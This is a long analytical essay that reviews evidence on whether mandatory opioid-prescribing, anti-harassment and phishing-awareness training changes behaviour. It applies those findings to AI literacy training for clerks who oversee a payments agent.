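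Heyward and colleagues found that doctors who had taken one of the courses scored about 85% on a knowledge survey, against 80% for those who had not. This comparison is weak because nobody tested the doctors beforehand, and in one survey a third of the supposedly untrained group said they had taken a course. Nobody linked training records to prescriptions either, so the FDA could not tell whether trained doctors prescribed differently.

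Prescriptions of long-acting opioids fell by 6.9% after the programme began, but prescriptions of short-acting opioids, which the programme did not cover, fell by 15.6% over the same period. Something else was driving prescriptions down, so the 6.9% fall alone does not show that the programme worked.

The US health department's inspector general called the effectiveness of the FDA's opioid programmes uncertain in *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*. The inspector general also called for compulsory training of opioid prescribers, but the FDA disagreed, according to Citeline's *US FDA Needs ‘More Streamlined’ REMS Enforcement Authority, Inspector General Says*. Congress settled the matter by requiring nearly everyone who registers to prescribe controlled drugs to complete a one-off eight hours of training on addiction. The requirement took effect in June 2023.

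### State mandates and everything else that changed

The effect of compulsory courses on opioid prescribing is hard to isolate because other possible causes changed at the same time, a problem researchers call confounding. During the 2010s, states set up prescription databases, regulated pain clinics and limited doses, while medical guidelines changed and the death toll was constantly in the news. If a state introduced compulsory courses in the same years, any of these could have contributed to a fall in prescribing. According to a study of state prescribing laws reported in Medical Economics, the national decline was due more to guidelines, professional norms and other factors than to the laws.

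A mandate can easily get credit for a wider trend, as happened in Kentucky. In 2012 the state passed a law that regulated controlled-drug prescribing and required education on opioids. Chahal and Northrip (2019), in *Tackling the Opioid Epidemic*, report that their training organisation taught 8,893 people, that more than 6,000 committed to changing their practice, and that prescriptions of buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, rose between 2012 and 2016. They attribute the rise to those commitments, but buprenorphine treatment per person grew by about 60% nationwide over the same period.

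*Association of Selected State Policies and Requirements for Buprenorphine Treatment* (Stein, Saloner and colleagues, 2023) provides the national figures and handles confounding far better. The researchers used pharmacy records covering about 90% of retail prescriptions from 2006 to 2018, and compared counties before and after their states adopted any of six policies. Because states adopted the policies at different times, the researchers could estimate each policy's association with treatment while holding the others constant. Where states required doctors to study addiction to keep their licences, treatment rose by 7.0 patient-months per 1,000 residents in the first year and 11.4 by the fifth. Extra compulsory education for buprenorphine prescribers was associated with even larger increases. The other four policies, which included prescription databases and wider public insurance, had no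 clear association with treatment.

This is the most encouraging evidence for compulsory education, but the increase is suspiciously large. The estimate for the fifth year is half the 2018 national average of 22.8 patient-months per 1,000 residents, yet the training may have taken only a few hours. The confidence interval is also wide, from 0.6 to 22.3. Treatment had already started to rise in the year before the requirements took effect. Doctors may have taken the courses early, or these states may have been expanding addiction treatment in other ways that the model did not include. *High-volume buprenorphine prescribers* (2025), which also controls for other policies, found no significant change after such mandates in the share of prescribers who treat many patients. Both results can be true because total treatment can grow without any change in that share.

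Even a study of individual doctors can be confounded if they choose whether to take part. *Impact of an Asynchronous Spaced Education Learning Intervention* followed emergency clinicians around the time of a change in state law, when some of them enrolled in a course of short quizzes on pain treatment. Opioid prescriptions fell among all the clinicians, and more so among those who enrolled. The quizzes may have helped, but clinicians who volunteer for a course on careful prescribing probably already wanted to prescribe more carefully.

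None of these studies randomly assigned the requirement itself, although a state could do so by phasing it in.

### Do small effects add up?

Defenders of compulsory education can argue that a small average effect adds up across a large profession. If 100,000 patients a year need a certain test, an increase of 4 percentage points means 4,000 more of them get it. Stein and colleagues make a similar calculation for a county of 200,000 people, where ten extra patient-months of treatment per 1,000 residents come to 2,000 patient-months, or 333 more people treated for six months each.

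The arithmetic is right, but the hours spent on training add up in the same way. MDedge (2023) puts the total for the new federal requirement at 16 million hours, or roughly 9,000 years of full-time work. If the outcome is patients' health, the median gain of 0.10 points is 100 people in 100,000, not 4,000. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious the condition is and what else the time could be used for, such as giving doctors regular feedback on their own prescribing.

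The calculation is more favorable for the accounts team. A 90-minute course for twelve people takes 18 hours of staff time. A gain of 4 points would catch about 21 more wrong payments a year, which is less than an hour of training for each one. Even a small effect would therefore easily justify a short course if it is real and lasts the year, but neither is certain. Medical trials with longer follow-up tended to find smaller gains, and the 4 points come mostly from courses that taught clinicians to follow a particular recommendation. A general introduction to AI may have no effect on how many wrong payments staff catch.

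### From prescribing to overseeing agents

The gap between knowledge and practice very probably applies to AI literacy training too. Doctors have years of training, a professional duty to their patients and the power to change a prescription themselves, and they still don't put everything they know into practice. A clerk who passes a quiz on automation bias and then faces 1,000 approvals a week is in a weaker position to apply what they learned.

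Results from medicine could overstate or understate the effect of AI literacy training, because doctors already have training in their field. A doctor understands why opioid tolerance matters and can connect a new rule to that knowledge. A clerk may have no idea how an agent decides that two suppliers are the same company, and a short course may not be enough to explain it. But courses seem to help most when people start from a low level, and many people who supervise agents have never been taught how to do it.

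The bigger difference is that an overseer has to notice faults nobody has described in advance, among 990 payments that are fine. Many medical courses teach a specific action for a recognisable kind of patient, such as an annual eye examination for people with diabetes. Some of the accounts team's work is like that. "Phone the supplier before paying into a new account" is one action with a clear trigger, and the medical evidence gives some reason to think a course could make people do it more often. But trials that count recommended actions do not test whether people notice unexpected faults, and they do not usually count false alarms. Experiments in which doctors work with language models come closer to testing this.

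Medical rules also tend to last longer than facts about a particular agent. The warning about fentanyl and opioid tolerance stayed true throughout the five years that Rollman and colleagues examined. But a software update can change which invoices the payments agent gets wrong, and the clerks may keep checking for the old mistakes.

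## What mandatory anti-harassment training changes

Most of the clinicians in the medical trials had agreed to take their course. American employers have required staff to take courses on sexual harassment for decades, including some who resented it, so these courses are better for studying the effects of mandatory training. Harassment is a more sensitive subject than AI, because the course asks people to accept that they or their colleagues may behave badly. But in both fields an employer can have a legal reason to run the course whether or not it works.

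### The legal value of a course

In 1998 the US Supreme Court decided two cases about harassment by supervisors, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. Kimberly Ellerth, a salesperson, alleged constant harassment by her supervisor, according to FindLaw's *Supreme Court Finds Employers Liable for Sexual Harassment for Supervisors*. The Court held that employers are liable when a supervisor creates a hostile environment, but it gave them a defence if the victim had suffered no formal penalty such as dismissal or a lost promotion. The employer has to prove both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the help it offered.

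A course can support both parts of the defence. It is evidence that the employer took care, and if it taught staff how to complain, an employee who never complained looks less reasonable. Dobbin and Kalev (2019) report in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* that 74% of companies already had training by 1998, and 95% had a formal complaints procedure. Some states also require courses of a set length. California requires two hours for supervisors and one hour for other staff every two years.

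The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained in *Working Law* (2016) how symbolic compliance arises. Civil rights laws are often vague about what an employer must do, so personnel departments and lawyers settle on policies, complaints procedures and training courses. Judges then see the same programmes in every respectable company and start treating them as evidence of fair treatment, without closely checking whether they work.

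Suppose a warehouse company shows its staff an hour-long video every January and keeps their signatures as proof that they watched it. One supervisor keeps making sexual remarks to a packer, who says nothing because she expects a complaint to go nowhere. If she later sues, the company can produce the video, her signature and the complaints form she never used. The video then helps the company's case even though it didn't stop the remarks. The company may still lose, because she can argue that her silence was reasonable.

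Employers may know this. In an article carried by WRAL, an American news station, the psychologist Eden King said that organisations often train staff to avoid lawsuits or to tick a box for the federal equality regulator. Employers could treat AI literacy training the same way, particularly now that Article 4 asks for supporting measures rather than a level of literacy.

### Why harassment is hard to count

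Early surveys of US federal workers hint that training did little to reduce harassment. Almost no workers had received training in 1980, but three-quarters had completed a course by 1987. In both years, 42% of women said they had experienced at least one of six forms of harassment in the previous two years. In 1994, 44% did.

These figures can't show that training failed, because a course may teach people to recognise harassment that they would previously have put up with. If incidents fall by a fifth but women report a larger share of them, the survey total may not change. Complaints are even harder to interpret, since a rise can mean more harassment or more trust in the procedure. Similarly, if an accounts team reports more wrong payments after an AI literacy course, the agent may be making more mistakes or the clerks may be catching more of them.

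Dobbin and Kalev therefore used a proxy, the share of management jobs that women hold. Women often quit after being harassed, so a programme that reduces harassment should help a firm keep women who are managers or could become managers. The proxy is reasonable, but promotions, recruitment and childcare also affect that share.

### Managers, employees and complaints procedures

Dobbin and Kalev studied 805 private American employers, using data from 1971 to 2002. They asked the firms in 2002 when each programme had begun, and matched the answers to yearly government data on the firms' workforces. They compared each workplace with its own past, controlling for other personnel policies and for trends in its state and industry.

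| New programme | Average change afterwards | Where the change was clearest |
|---|---|---|
| Training for managers | More white, black and Asian-American women in management | White women: workplaces with few women managers. Black, Hispanic and Asian-American women: workplaces with the most |
| Training for all employees | Fewer white women in management | Workplaces with the most women managers |
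| Complaints procedure | Fewer Asian-American women in management | Black, Hispanic and Asian-American women: workplaces with few women managers |

Where women held the fewest management jobs, training for managers was followed by a 16% increase in white women managers. The increase is relative, so a 5% share of management jobs would rise to about 5.8%. Where women held more than 37.5% of management jobs, the increases for black, Hispanic and Asian-American women were each between 14% and 16%.

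Dobbin and Kalev attribute the contrast to how the courses portray the people who take them. Training for managers usually portrays them as helpers who should watch for signs of trouble and step in. Training for all employees usually lists forbidden behaviour and its punishments, which implies that the men taking it are suspects. Diversity training for managers did not have the same effect as their anti-harassment training, which counts against another explanation the researchers considered, that training managers merely signals that a firm cares about equality.

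The figures would fit equally well if the same lesson achieved more with managers because of their authority. Managers can discipline a harasser or move them to another team, while most employees can't. The survey recorded who took the training but not what it contained, so the study can't separate the effect of being cast as a helper from the effect of having power. Under either explanation, it makes sense that the AI Act requires overseers of high-risk systems to have authority as well as training.

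The study also did not assign programmes at random, and firms that chose to train their managers may have been improving in ways the controls missed. Its survey relied on firms' recollections and records of programmes that had started up to three decades earlier. Splitting three programmes by four groups of women and four kinds of workplace gives 48 estimates, and two or three would look significant by chance alone. The data end before online courses became widespread.

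### Adverse reactions among men

The best-known evidence that a course can backfire is Bingham and Scherer's *The Unexpected Effects of a Sexual Harassment Educational Program* (2001). They compared questionnaire answers from 197 university staff who had attended a session with answers from 319 who had not. Those who had attended knew more about harassment and felt more strongly that sexual behaviour is inappropriate at work. But the men who had attended were less likely than the other groups to recognise coercive harassment, less willing to report harassment and more likely to blame the victim.

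The session lasted 30 minutes, according to JD Supra's *Is Sexual Harassment Training A Turn-Off For Men?* It opened with a three-minute video in which the head of the university warned that perpetrators would face discipline. A man and a woman then gave a talk, and the audience had five minutes for questions. Some men could plausibly have left feeling accused. However, the answers came from people who chose to return a questionnaire, and attendees may have differed from non-attendees in ways unrelated to the session.

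Two randomised experiments give weaker support for backlash. In *Self-reported proclivity to harass as a moderator of the effectiveness* (2001), Robb and Doverspike gave an hour of training to some of 90 male undergraduates. It had a small negative effect on the attitudes of men who had already scored high on a scale of likelihood to harass. In *Male Gender Role Conflict, Sexual Harassment Tolerance*, Kearney, Rochlen and King assigned 98 men to training or no training. The trained men got better at identifying harassment. Their average tolerance of it did not change significantly, although reviewers sometimes list the experiment as evidence of backlash.

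### A compulsory course for 27,000 students

*Effects of Mandatory Sexual Misconduct Training on University Campuses* (Htun, Jensenius and colleagues, 2022) reports a better test of a compulsory course. A large public university in the western United States had to train about 27,000 students under an agreement with the Department of Justice, and students who did not sign up could not register for classes. The course was a one-hour lecture followed by about half an hour of discussion. The researchers surveyed some students just before the course and others just after, assigning them to the two groups at random or nearly so.

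The students learned what the university wanted to teach them. The share who recognised that showing someone nude pictures of another student is misconduct rose by 7 percentage points among men and 10 among women, from about 80%. Students also became less likely to agree with common myths about rape. Women's attitudes became less sexist, and men's did not get worse.

But some students applied the lesson too widely. Before the course, about 13% counted a compliment on someone's new jeans as sexual misconduct, and afterwards about 20% did. The researchers did not consider it misconduct, though the trainers had sometimes suggested it could be. Almost nobody in either group misclassified consensual sex, so the increase was in the ambiguous case, the compliment.

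The most worrying result was that women were almost 13 points less likely after the course to say they would report an assault to the university, even though the course was supposed to encourage reporting. Men's answers hardly changed. Some women said in interviews that the course had made reporting sound like a lot of work, and others doubted that it would lead to anything. The study measured what women said they would do minutes after a lecture, not whether they reported real assaults. Women who answered beforehand may also have overstated their willingness because they knew what the session was about. Still, the drop appeared in all three rounds of the study.

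In interviews with 37 students, 63% of the men were negative about the training, compared with 39% of the women, and several men said they disliked being forced to attend. But the surveys found no sign that this resentment made men more sexist. *Targeting Attitudes to Combat Sexual Harassment* (Folke, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) wrongly cites this study among those that found more tolerance of harassment in likely perpetrators. The study's adverse result was lower willingness to report harassment among women.

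### What reviews of the field find

The gain in knowledge is typical. In *Sexual harassment training effectiveness*, Roehling and Huang (2018) set out to review the research from every discipline that had studied these courses. Htun and colleagues cite this review as showing that training increased knowledge of the rules and of what counts as misconduct in most studies. There is much less evidence that this knowledge changes what people do.

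Some reviewers are more positive. Comcare, an Australian government agency for workplace safety, describes six studies of training and education that found benefits, including more knowledge and more confidence in responding to and reporting harassment. Some also found less unwanted sexual conduct. But *Work-related sexual and gender harassment*, a 2023 article on prevention, concludes that no intervention has strongly documented effects on harassing behaviour at work. Both can be right, because the few favourable studies may not be rigorous enough to settle the question.

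### Attitudes and behaviour in one company

Diversity training, which covers prejudice more broadly, has been tested in one of the largest workplace experiments. *The mixed effects of online diversity training* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment at a global company that invited 10,983 salaried employees to take an hour-long online course. Despite strong encouragement, only 3,016 (27%) joined the study and started the course, almost exactly the share of American prescribers who took the optional opioid courses. The researchers randomly assigned two-thirds of the participants to a course on stereotypes and bias, and the rest to a similar-looking course on listening and making colleagues feel safe to speak up.

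At the end of the course, trained employees expressed more support for women than the control group did (by 0.15 standard deviations). They were also more willing to admit that they were as biased as other people (0.22), and chose more inclusive responses to hypothetical workplace situations (0.15). Employees may partly have been giving the answers they thought the company wanted.

The company measured behaviour through three real programmes with no visible link to the course. Three weeks after recruitment for the course ended, it invited employees to choose colleagues to mentor informally over coffee. At six weeks it asked them to nominate someone for excellent work, and at fourteen weeks it asked whether they would spend 15 minutes on the phone with a new hire, who was randomly either a man or a woman. The course had no clear overall effect on how employees treated women in any of the three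 programmes.

The course did change behaviour in some groups. Women in the United States invited about one more woman to coffee for every five who took the course, mostly because they sought out senior colleagues. American employees nominated slightly more colleagues from racial minorities, but employees from those minorities accounted for the increase. Attitudes improved most among employees who had been less supportive of women to begin with, but these employees changed their behaviour least, so an evaluation based only on the questionnaire would have wrongly suggested that the course worked best for them.

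Chang and colleagues found no backlash, but the course was voluntary, so we can learn little from this about employees who would have resented having to take it.

### Trials that ask women about harassment

In *Tackling Sexual Harassment*, Sharma went further and randomly chose which college classes in Delhi would have their male students trained, then asked the women in those classes whether classmates had harassed them. The course lasted up to five hours and combined the law with discussion of hypothetical cases and anonymous accounts from women. It was held during regular class time, and students did not know beforehand which sessions would include it. Fewer than 3% dropped out. The training was close to compulsory for the men, but they did not get the months of reminders that can annoy people in advance.

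After three to four months, women in the trained classes reported 0.06 standard deviations less harassment. The most extreme kind, such as groping, fell from 1% to zero. Two to three years later, these women still reported less harassment, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the pandemic had disrupted college life and made incidents harder to recall.

The men's own attitudes barely changed, but they came to believe that their peers disapproved of harassment more than they had thought. Sharma argues that fear of this disapproval improved their behaviour. Training women instead of men had no detectable effect. As a side effect, romantic relationships within the trained classes became rarer. Sharma suggests that women became more cautious because they could no longer tell decent men from men who were only behaving well in front of others.

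Folke and colleagues tested a much smaller intervention on 949 recruits at a Norwegian military boot camp. They used a survey on arrival to tell recruits in randomly chosen rooms that many earlier recruits thought sexualised jokes could count as harassment, and that women did as well as men on military tests. Tolerance of harassment fell by 0.45 standard deviations immediately and was still 0.23 lower eight weeks later. Folke and colleagues put the lasting effect at roughly ten times the long-run gains from conventional courses found in a 2022 meta-analysis by Roehling, Wu and colleagues. The most tolerant men did not become more tolerant. Women in the treated rooms reported about a third less harassment by roommates, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

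Bystander training, which teaches people to notice trouble and step in, comes closest to what overseers do. According to Dobbin and Kalev, a meta-analysis of campus studies found that it raised people's confidence, their intention to intervene and how often they helped others. In another study, soldiers who had taken such a course were more likely four months later to say that they had intervened to stop an assault or stalking. Most of this evidence is self-reported, and people who have just been taught that they should intervene may overstate how often they did.

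### Does compulsion itself do harm?

None of these researchers randomly made a course compulsory for some people and optional for others, so the closest evidence is a comparison between studies. *The impact of diversity training on workplace behavior* (2025), a meta-analysis of 12 studies that measured conduct at work at least a week after training, found an average improvement of 0.29 standard deviations. The average improvement was 0.25 in the seven studies of voluntary courses and 0.09 in the three of compulsory ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few studies of compulsory courses, only a very large difference would have been.

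The same data give a stronger reason to doubt self-reports. The average improvement was 0.40 in the nine studies that relied on trainees' own accounts and −0.04 in the two that relied entirely on other evidence. One of those two was Chang and colleagues' experiment. In the other, a year after compulsory training, Sanchez and Medkik asked the colleagues of American county managers how the managers treated people from other cultures. The colleagues rated the trained managers worse. The researchers thought this was partly because the managers had seen the course as a punishment, but the managers had not been assigned to training at random.

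Backlash therefore looks real but limited. It appears mostly in small or non-random studies, often among men already inclined to harass, and not in the larger and more recent experiments. More often, people learn the rules and behave much as before. Making a course mandatory may weaken it slightly, but it also brings in people who would never volunteer, and who may need it most.

### What could carry over to AI courses

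None of these experiments involved AI, so applying them to the accounts team is inference. AI training seems much less likely to cause resentment or threaten anyone's identity. A man taking a harassment course can come away feeling that he is the danger, while a clerk taking an AI course learns that the machine may be wrong and is asked to help catch its mistakes. But an experienced clerk may hear a lesson on automation bias as an accusation of laziness, and someone who expects the agent to take their job may dislike learning to supervise it. Boredom is a more likely problem than anger. One student at Htun's university complained of "being talked to like a child", and a clerk who has checked invoices for twenty years could easily feel the same about being taught that computers make mistakes.

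Box-ticking seems likely to carry over to AI literacy training, because it depends on the employer's incentives and not on the course's subject. If attendance is enough to protect the company, a cheap course that everyone finishes is more attractive than a demanding one that some people fail.

A false sense of security could do more damage. Once the accounts team has its certificates, a manager might drop the second signature on large payments or raise the workload from 1,000 payments a week to 1,500. Each clerk might also check less carefully, assuming that twelve trained colleagues will catch any missed errors. Either change could leave oversight worse than before the course, even if everyone learned something from it. The harassment studies did not measure this kind of complacency, so the size of the effect is unknown.

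Like the students who became suspicious of a compliment, clerks might become suspicious of sound payments after a course. If the training made them hold back an extra 7% of sound payments, they would stop about 69 more each week to catch some of the ten bad ones. The fall in women's willingness to report also suggests that course designers should be careful about how they describe the procedure for raising a problem. A clerk who learns that stopping the agent means filling in three forms and explaining the delay to a supplier may let a doubtful payment through.

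The Delhi experiment is an argument for making training mandatory. The men there behaved better because they had taken the course together and thought their classmates now disapproved of harassment. If a whole accounts team takes a course, each clerk knows the others have also heard that it is fine to stop a payment and turn out to be wrong. An optional course that only the keenest clerks attend is less likely to create that shared understanding.

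## What security-awareness training changes

Much security-awareness training concerns phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that seems to come from a trusted source to steal a password or install harmful software. Spotting these emails is more like supervising an AI agent than anything in medical or anti-harassment courses, because staff have to notice a rare bad item among many good ones while doing their other work. Researchers can also send staff harmless fake phishing emails and record what they do instead of asking them.

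Security-awareness training is often compulsory too. Grant Ho, a computer scientist who studies it, says in a University of Chicago article that employees often have to take a yearly course because of insurers or regulators.

### The annual course and the lesson after a click

The annual course is usually a set of online videos with a quiz, and the personnel department tracks who has finished it. In embedded training, the employer sends staff a simulated phishing email, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the trick and how to spot it next time. The theory is that people learn best right after a mistake.

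For the accounts team, the equivalent of the annual course would be a yearly module on how payment agents fail. Embedded training would mean putting a fake payment with an error in the queue and showing a short lesson to any clerk who approved it.

### A trial at a large hospital

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of embedded training at UC San Diego Health, an American medical centre. More than 19,500 employees, from nurses to finance staff, received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The hospital used ten emails and randomly assigned staff to five groups of about 3,950. People in the control group who clicked saw an error message that did not mention phishing. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page. The page was either a static list of tips or an interactive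 exercise, and it covered either phishing in general or the email the person had just clicked on.

On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, and their odds of failing were 9.5% lower. With so many people, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. No training format consistently did best.

| Subject of the fake email | Control group who clicked | Range across the four trained groups |
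|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

The choice of email mattered far more than the training. Across all groups, 1.8% of recipients clicked on the password email and 30.8% on the one about vacation policy. If an employer sent the vacation email before a course and the password email after it, failures would fall from 31% to 2%, and the course would appear to work even if nobody learned anything. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, by Sommestad and Karlzén, reports an average of 21%, calculated from 48 papers. For the same reason, such an average is little use as a benchmark for any one employer.

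The 1.7-point difference may understate a lesson's effect on the people who see it. Embedded training reaches only people who click. In the first month 9.7% of staff clicked, and by the end 56% had clicked at least once. If a third of the people in the trained groups had seen a lesson by a typical month, and the lessons caused the whole difference, the effect on those people would be about 5 points. But 1.7 points is the right figure for an employer deciding whether to buy the programme, because it is the gain across the whole workforce.

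### Most people closed the page

Staff completed just under 24% of the training sessions, and over half of all sessions ended within 10 seconds. Between 37% and 51% of sessions, depending on the format, lasted no measurable time, although software that blocks scripts may explain some of these. Staff completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of repeat ones, so they did not seem to be tiring of the lessons. Ho and colleagues think it more likely that employees treat security as secondary to whatever else they are trying to do.

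The most hopeful result is that employees who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than colleagues in the interactive groups who had not. However, the employees who finished were not chosen at random. People who patiently answer every question about a fake email may already be careful readers of real ones.

Ho and colleagues reply that if careful people were simply more likely to finish training, those who completed a static page should also have done better, and they did not. This is some evidence of a real benefit, but it isn't conclusive. Finishing an interactive exercise takes more patience than scrolling to the bottom of a page, so the staff who finish one may be more careful than those who finish a static page. Staff completed between 16% and 24% of interactive sessions, depending on the version, and between 24% and 33% of static ones. Making everyone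 else finish might achieve much less than a 19% reduction.

### Testing the annual course

The hospital randomised only the training that followed a click. Every employee had to take the annual course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Ho and colleagues checked whether people who had taken the course recently clicked less than people who had taken it many months earlier, and found no significant relationship. For every extra 30 days since the course, the odds of clicking were 0.2% lower. If the course had taught something useful that people gradually forgot, the odds would have risen with time.

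This evidence is weaker than UC San Diego suggests in the headline of its own summary, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*. A course that helped everyone permanently would produce the same flat line as one that helped nobody. A permanent benefit is unlikely, but ruling it out requires a comparison with untrained staff.

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) compared trained and untrained staff at an American financial technology company where the course was compulsory. The company randomly assigned staff to video lectures with a quiz, to the same lectures plus interactive exercises, or to a control group that took the course only after the study. Each of the 12,511 people who completed the study then received one simulated phishing email within three months. Trained staff were slightly more likely than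 untrained staff to click (10.5% against 9.8%) and to report the email as suspicious (9.7% against 8.9%), but neither difference was statistically significant. The interactive exercises had no clear further effect.

The paper's title overstates the result, though. The company had to train nearly everyone that year to comply with its rules, which left a control group of only 462 people, about 45 of whom clicked. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the click rates, runs from about 2 percentage points lower among trained staff to 3.5 points higher. A large average benefit is unlikely, but the trial can't rule out one as big as the hospital's 1.7 points.

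Security staff at the company had also graded the emails by difficulty, using a scale from the American standards agency NIST. Recipients clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails and 15.0% of the hard ones. Rozema and Davis point out that a company can report a click rate of around 2% by sending easy fakes. Training may have helped with the hard emails, where its estimated effect was more than 9 points better than on the easy ones. But probably fewer than 200 untrained people received a hard email, so this result needs to be tested in another trial.

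An earlier result from the same project shows why. In a 2025 conference poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, Rozema and Davis reported that interactive training had increased reporting by 37%, and the abstract gave a sample of about 4,000. In the full sample, reporting was about 11% higher in the interactive group than in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Lessons, warnings and reminders

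Embedded training seems to have done harm in one large trial. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports on a company that sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. A randomly chosen half saw a training page, which they did not have to read, if they did something dangerous such as entering their password. This half clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the other half, and took dangerous actions 2,730 times, against 2,155. Those dangerous actions equal roughly 4.6% of the emails sent to the first half and 3.7% of those sent to the other.

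A false sense of security could explain this. In a questionnaire after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have believed the page had blocked a real attack. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation remains a guess.

The company also tried something simpler, a banner at the top of the fake email warning that it looked suspicious. The third of staff who never saw a banner clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for the third who saw a short banner and 1,289 for the third who saw a more detailed one. Banners cut clicks by about two-thirds in a workforce where the lesson made things worse. They would probably do less well in everyday use, because in the trial they appeared on the fakes but not on genuine emails that looked suspicious.

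In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tested which part of embedded training works. A Swiss company sent three fake phishing emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks in 2021. Some of those who entered their password saw a training page. Others received an email the next morning, instead of a lesson, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. The control group did not find out that they had failed.

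| Among people who failed at least once | Clicked on all three fakes | Entered a password all three times |
|---|---|---|
| No response from the company | 15.0% | 7.9% |
| Training page only | 12.6% | 0.7% |
| Warning email only | 6.6% | 1.5% |

The warning worked at least as well as the lesson. Each group had only 127 to 151 people, so 0.7% is a single person, but combining the two measures worked no better than using either alone. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from reminding people of the danger, not from what the page teaches. Their interviews support this, since almost nobody had read the page, and the few who had read it felt they already knew its contents. They had failed because they were busy. One described working through a full inbox as "Next, next, next", which sounds much like the approval fatigue of people who supervise agents. However, the warnings included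 a threat and involved the employee's manager, so fear may explain part of the effect.

The trial also required people in the warning groups who failed twice to complete the training. They did no better afterwards than similar people who did not have to complete it. Each group compared had at most a few dozen people, so the trial could have missed a useful effect. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, describes a larger study at an American healthcare organisation with more than 5,400 employees. After 15 simulated campaigns, the organisation made everyone who had clicked at least five times take a course. The course had little effect on their click rates over the next five campaigns, and they remained more likely to click than their colleagues.

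*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why some people keep clicking on simulated phishing emails. It analyses 17 campaigns covering 19,341 staff at a large research university between 2016 and 2020. Staff who clicked on one email, and therefore saw a lesson, clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people, such as job pressure. After adjusting for these, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The increase was larger when the next email used similar tricks.

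Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the study can't show whether the lesson did harm or just failed to undo a habit. Lessons that appealed to emotion or explicitly told staff to report suspicious emails were followed by much less repeat clicking. This is useful for course designers, but each lesson was used in only one campaign, so it is hard to separate the lesson's effect from the email's.

### How quickly the benefit fades

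Ho and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which people did better on security quizzes straight after training, but the improvement disappeared within a month in one study and was gone after four or five months in others. Cybersecurity Dive describes a 2020 study in which people were still better at telling real emails from fakes after four months, but not after six. If the effects of annual courses fade at this rate, staff spend at least half of each year no better prepared than before the training.

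The randomised trials fit this pattern. The six-week trial sent emails a few weeks apart and found a clear benefit among people who had failed. The hospital sent monthly emails and found a small benefit. The 15-month trial sent emails about two months apart and found none. The trials differ in many other ways, so the spacing may not be the reason. But Lain and colleagues suggest that people lose alertness over time, not knowledge. If so, an accounts team might gain more from a one-line weekly reminder than from a longer yearly course.

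### Why other studies find large benefits

Plenty of research is more favourable to training. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024), in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, combined 69 studies and found an average improvement of 0.75 standard deviations, a large effect for any kind of course. Knowledge, attitudes and similar outcomes improved by 1.02 standard deviations, but behaviour improved by only 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect on behaviour could be nothing or could be quite large. The studies of behaviour included people's own reports as well as recorded clicks, according to Prümmer's summary on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog. No teaching method did significantly better than the others.

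Laboratory studies also tend to find that training works. The volunteers in these studies pay attention to the material, spending 15 minutes on it in one study, and they know that some of the emails they see may be fake. The results are good evidence that people can learn to recognise phishing, but not that they will use the skill at work.

Some favourable studies took place in real workplaces. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of a European group of companies through 2024. Anyone who fell for a simulated phishing email had to complete a short course before returning to regular work. All staff also took a yearly course with a test, and there were two company-wide sessions. The rate of successful attacks halved within six months.

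That could be a real effect, since this programme required far more of people than a page they could close. But the programme covered everyone, so there was no control group. The success rate of individual emails ranged from 0% to 36%, so a different mix of emails could halve the overall rate by itself. New staff also joined during the year, and most people were on holiday in July and August.

A study by Siadati and colleagues, mentioned by Ho and colleagues, deals with part of this problem. Siadati and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the effect of eight months of embedded training at an organisation with 19,000 employees, and concluded that people got better at spotting persuasive fakes. In another study, Korean organisations that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents, though organisations that take training seriously probably also buy better software.

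Randomised trials in real workplaces deserve the most weight. Their results for whole workforces range from slight harm to a small benefit. An earlier trial by Caputo and colleagues, which Ho and colleagues cite, found no significant difference.

### From fake emails to agents' mistakes

If an AI literacy course had the same effect as the hospital's embedded training, the share of wrong payments that the accounts team misses would fall by 1.7 percentage points. With ten wrong payments a week, the team would catch about one more every six weeks, or nine a year.

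Training may do more for clerks who supervise a payments agent than for the hospital's staff, because spotting wrong payments is the clerks' job, while spotting fake emails distracts nurses from theirs. But a busy person can safely ignore a phishing email, whereas the quickest way to clear a queue of an agent's approval requests is to say yes, which releases the money.

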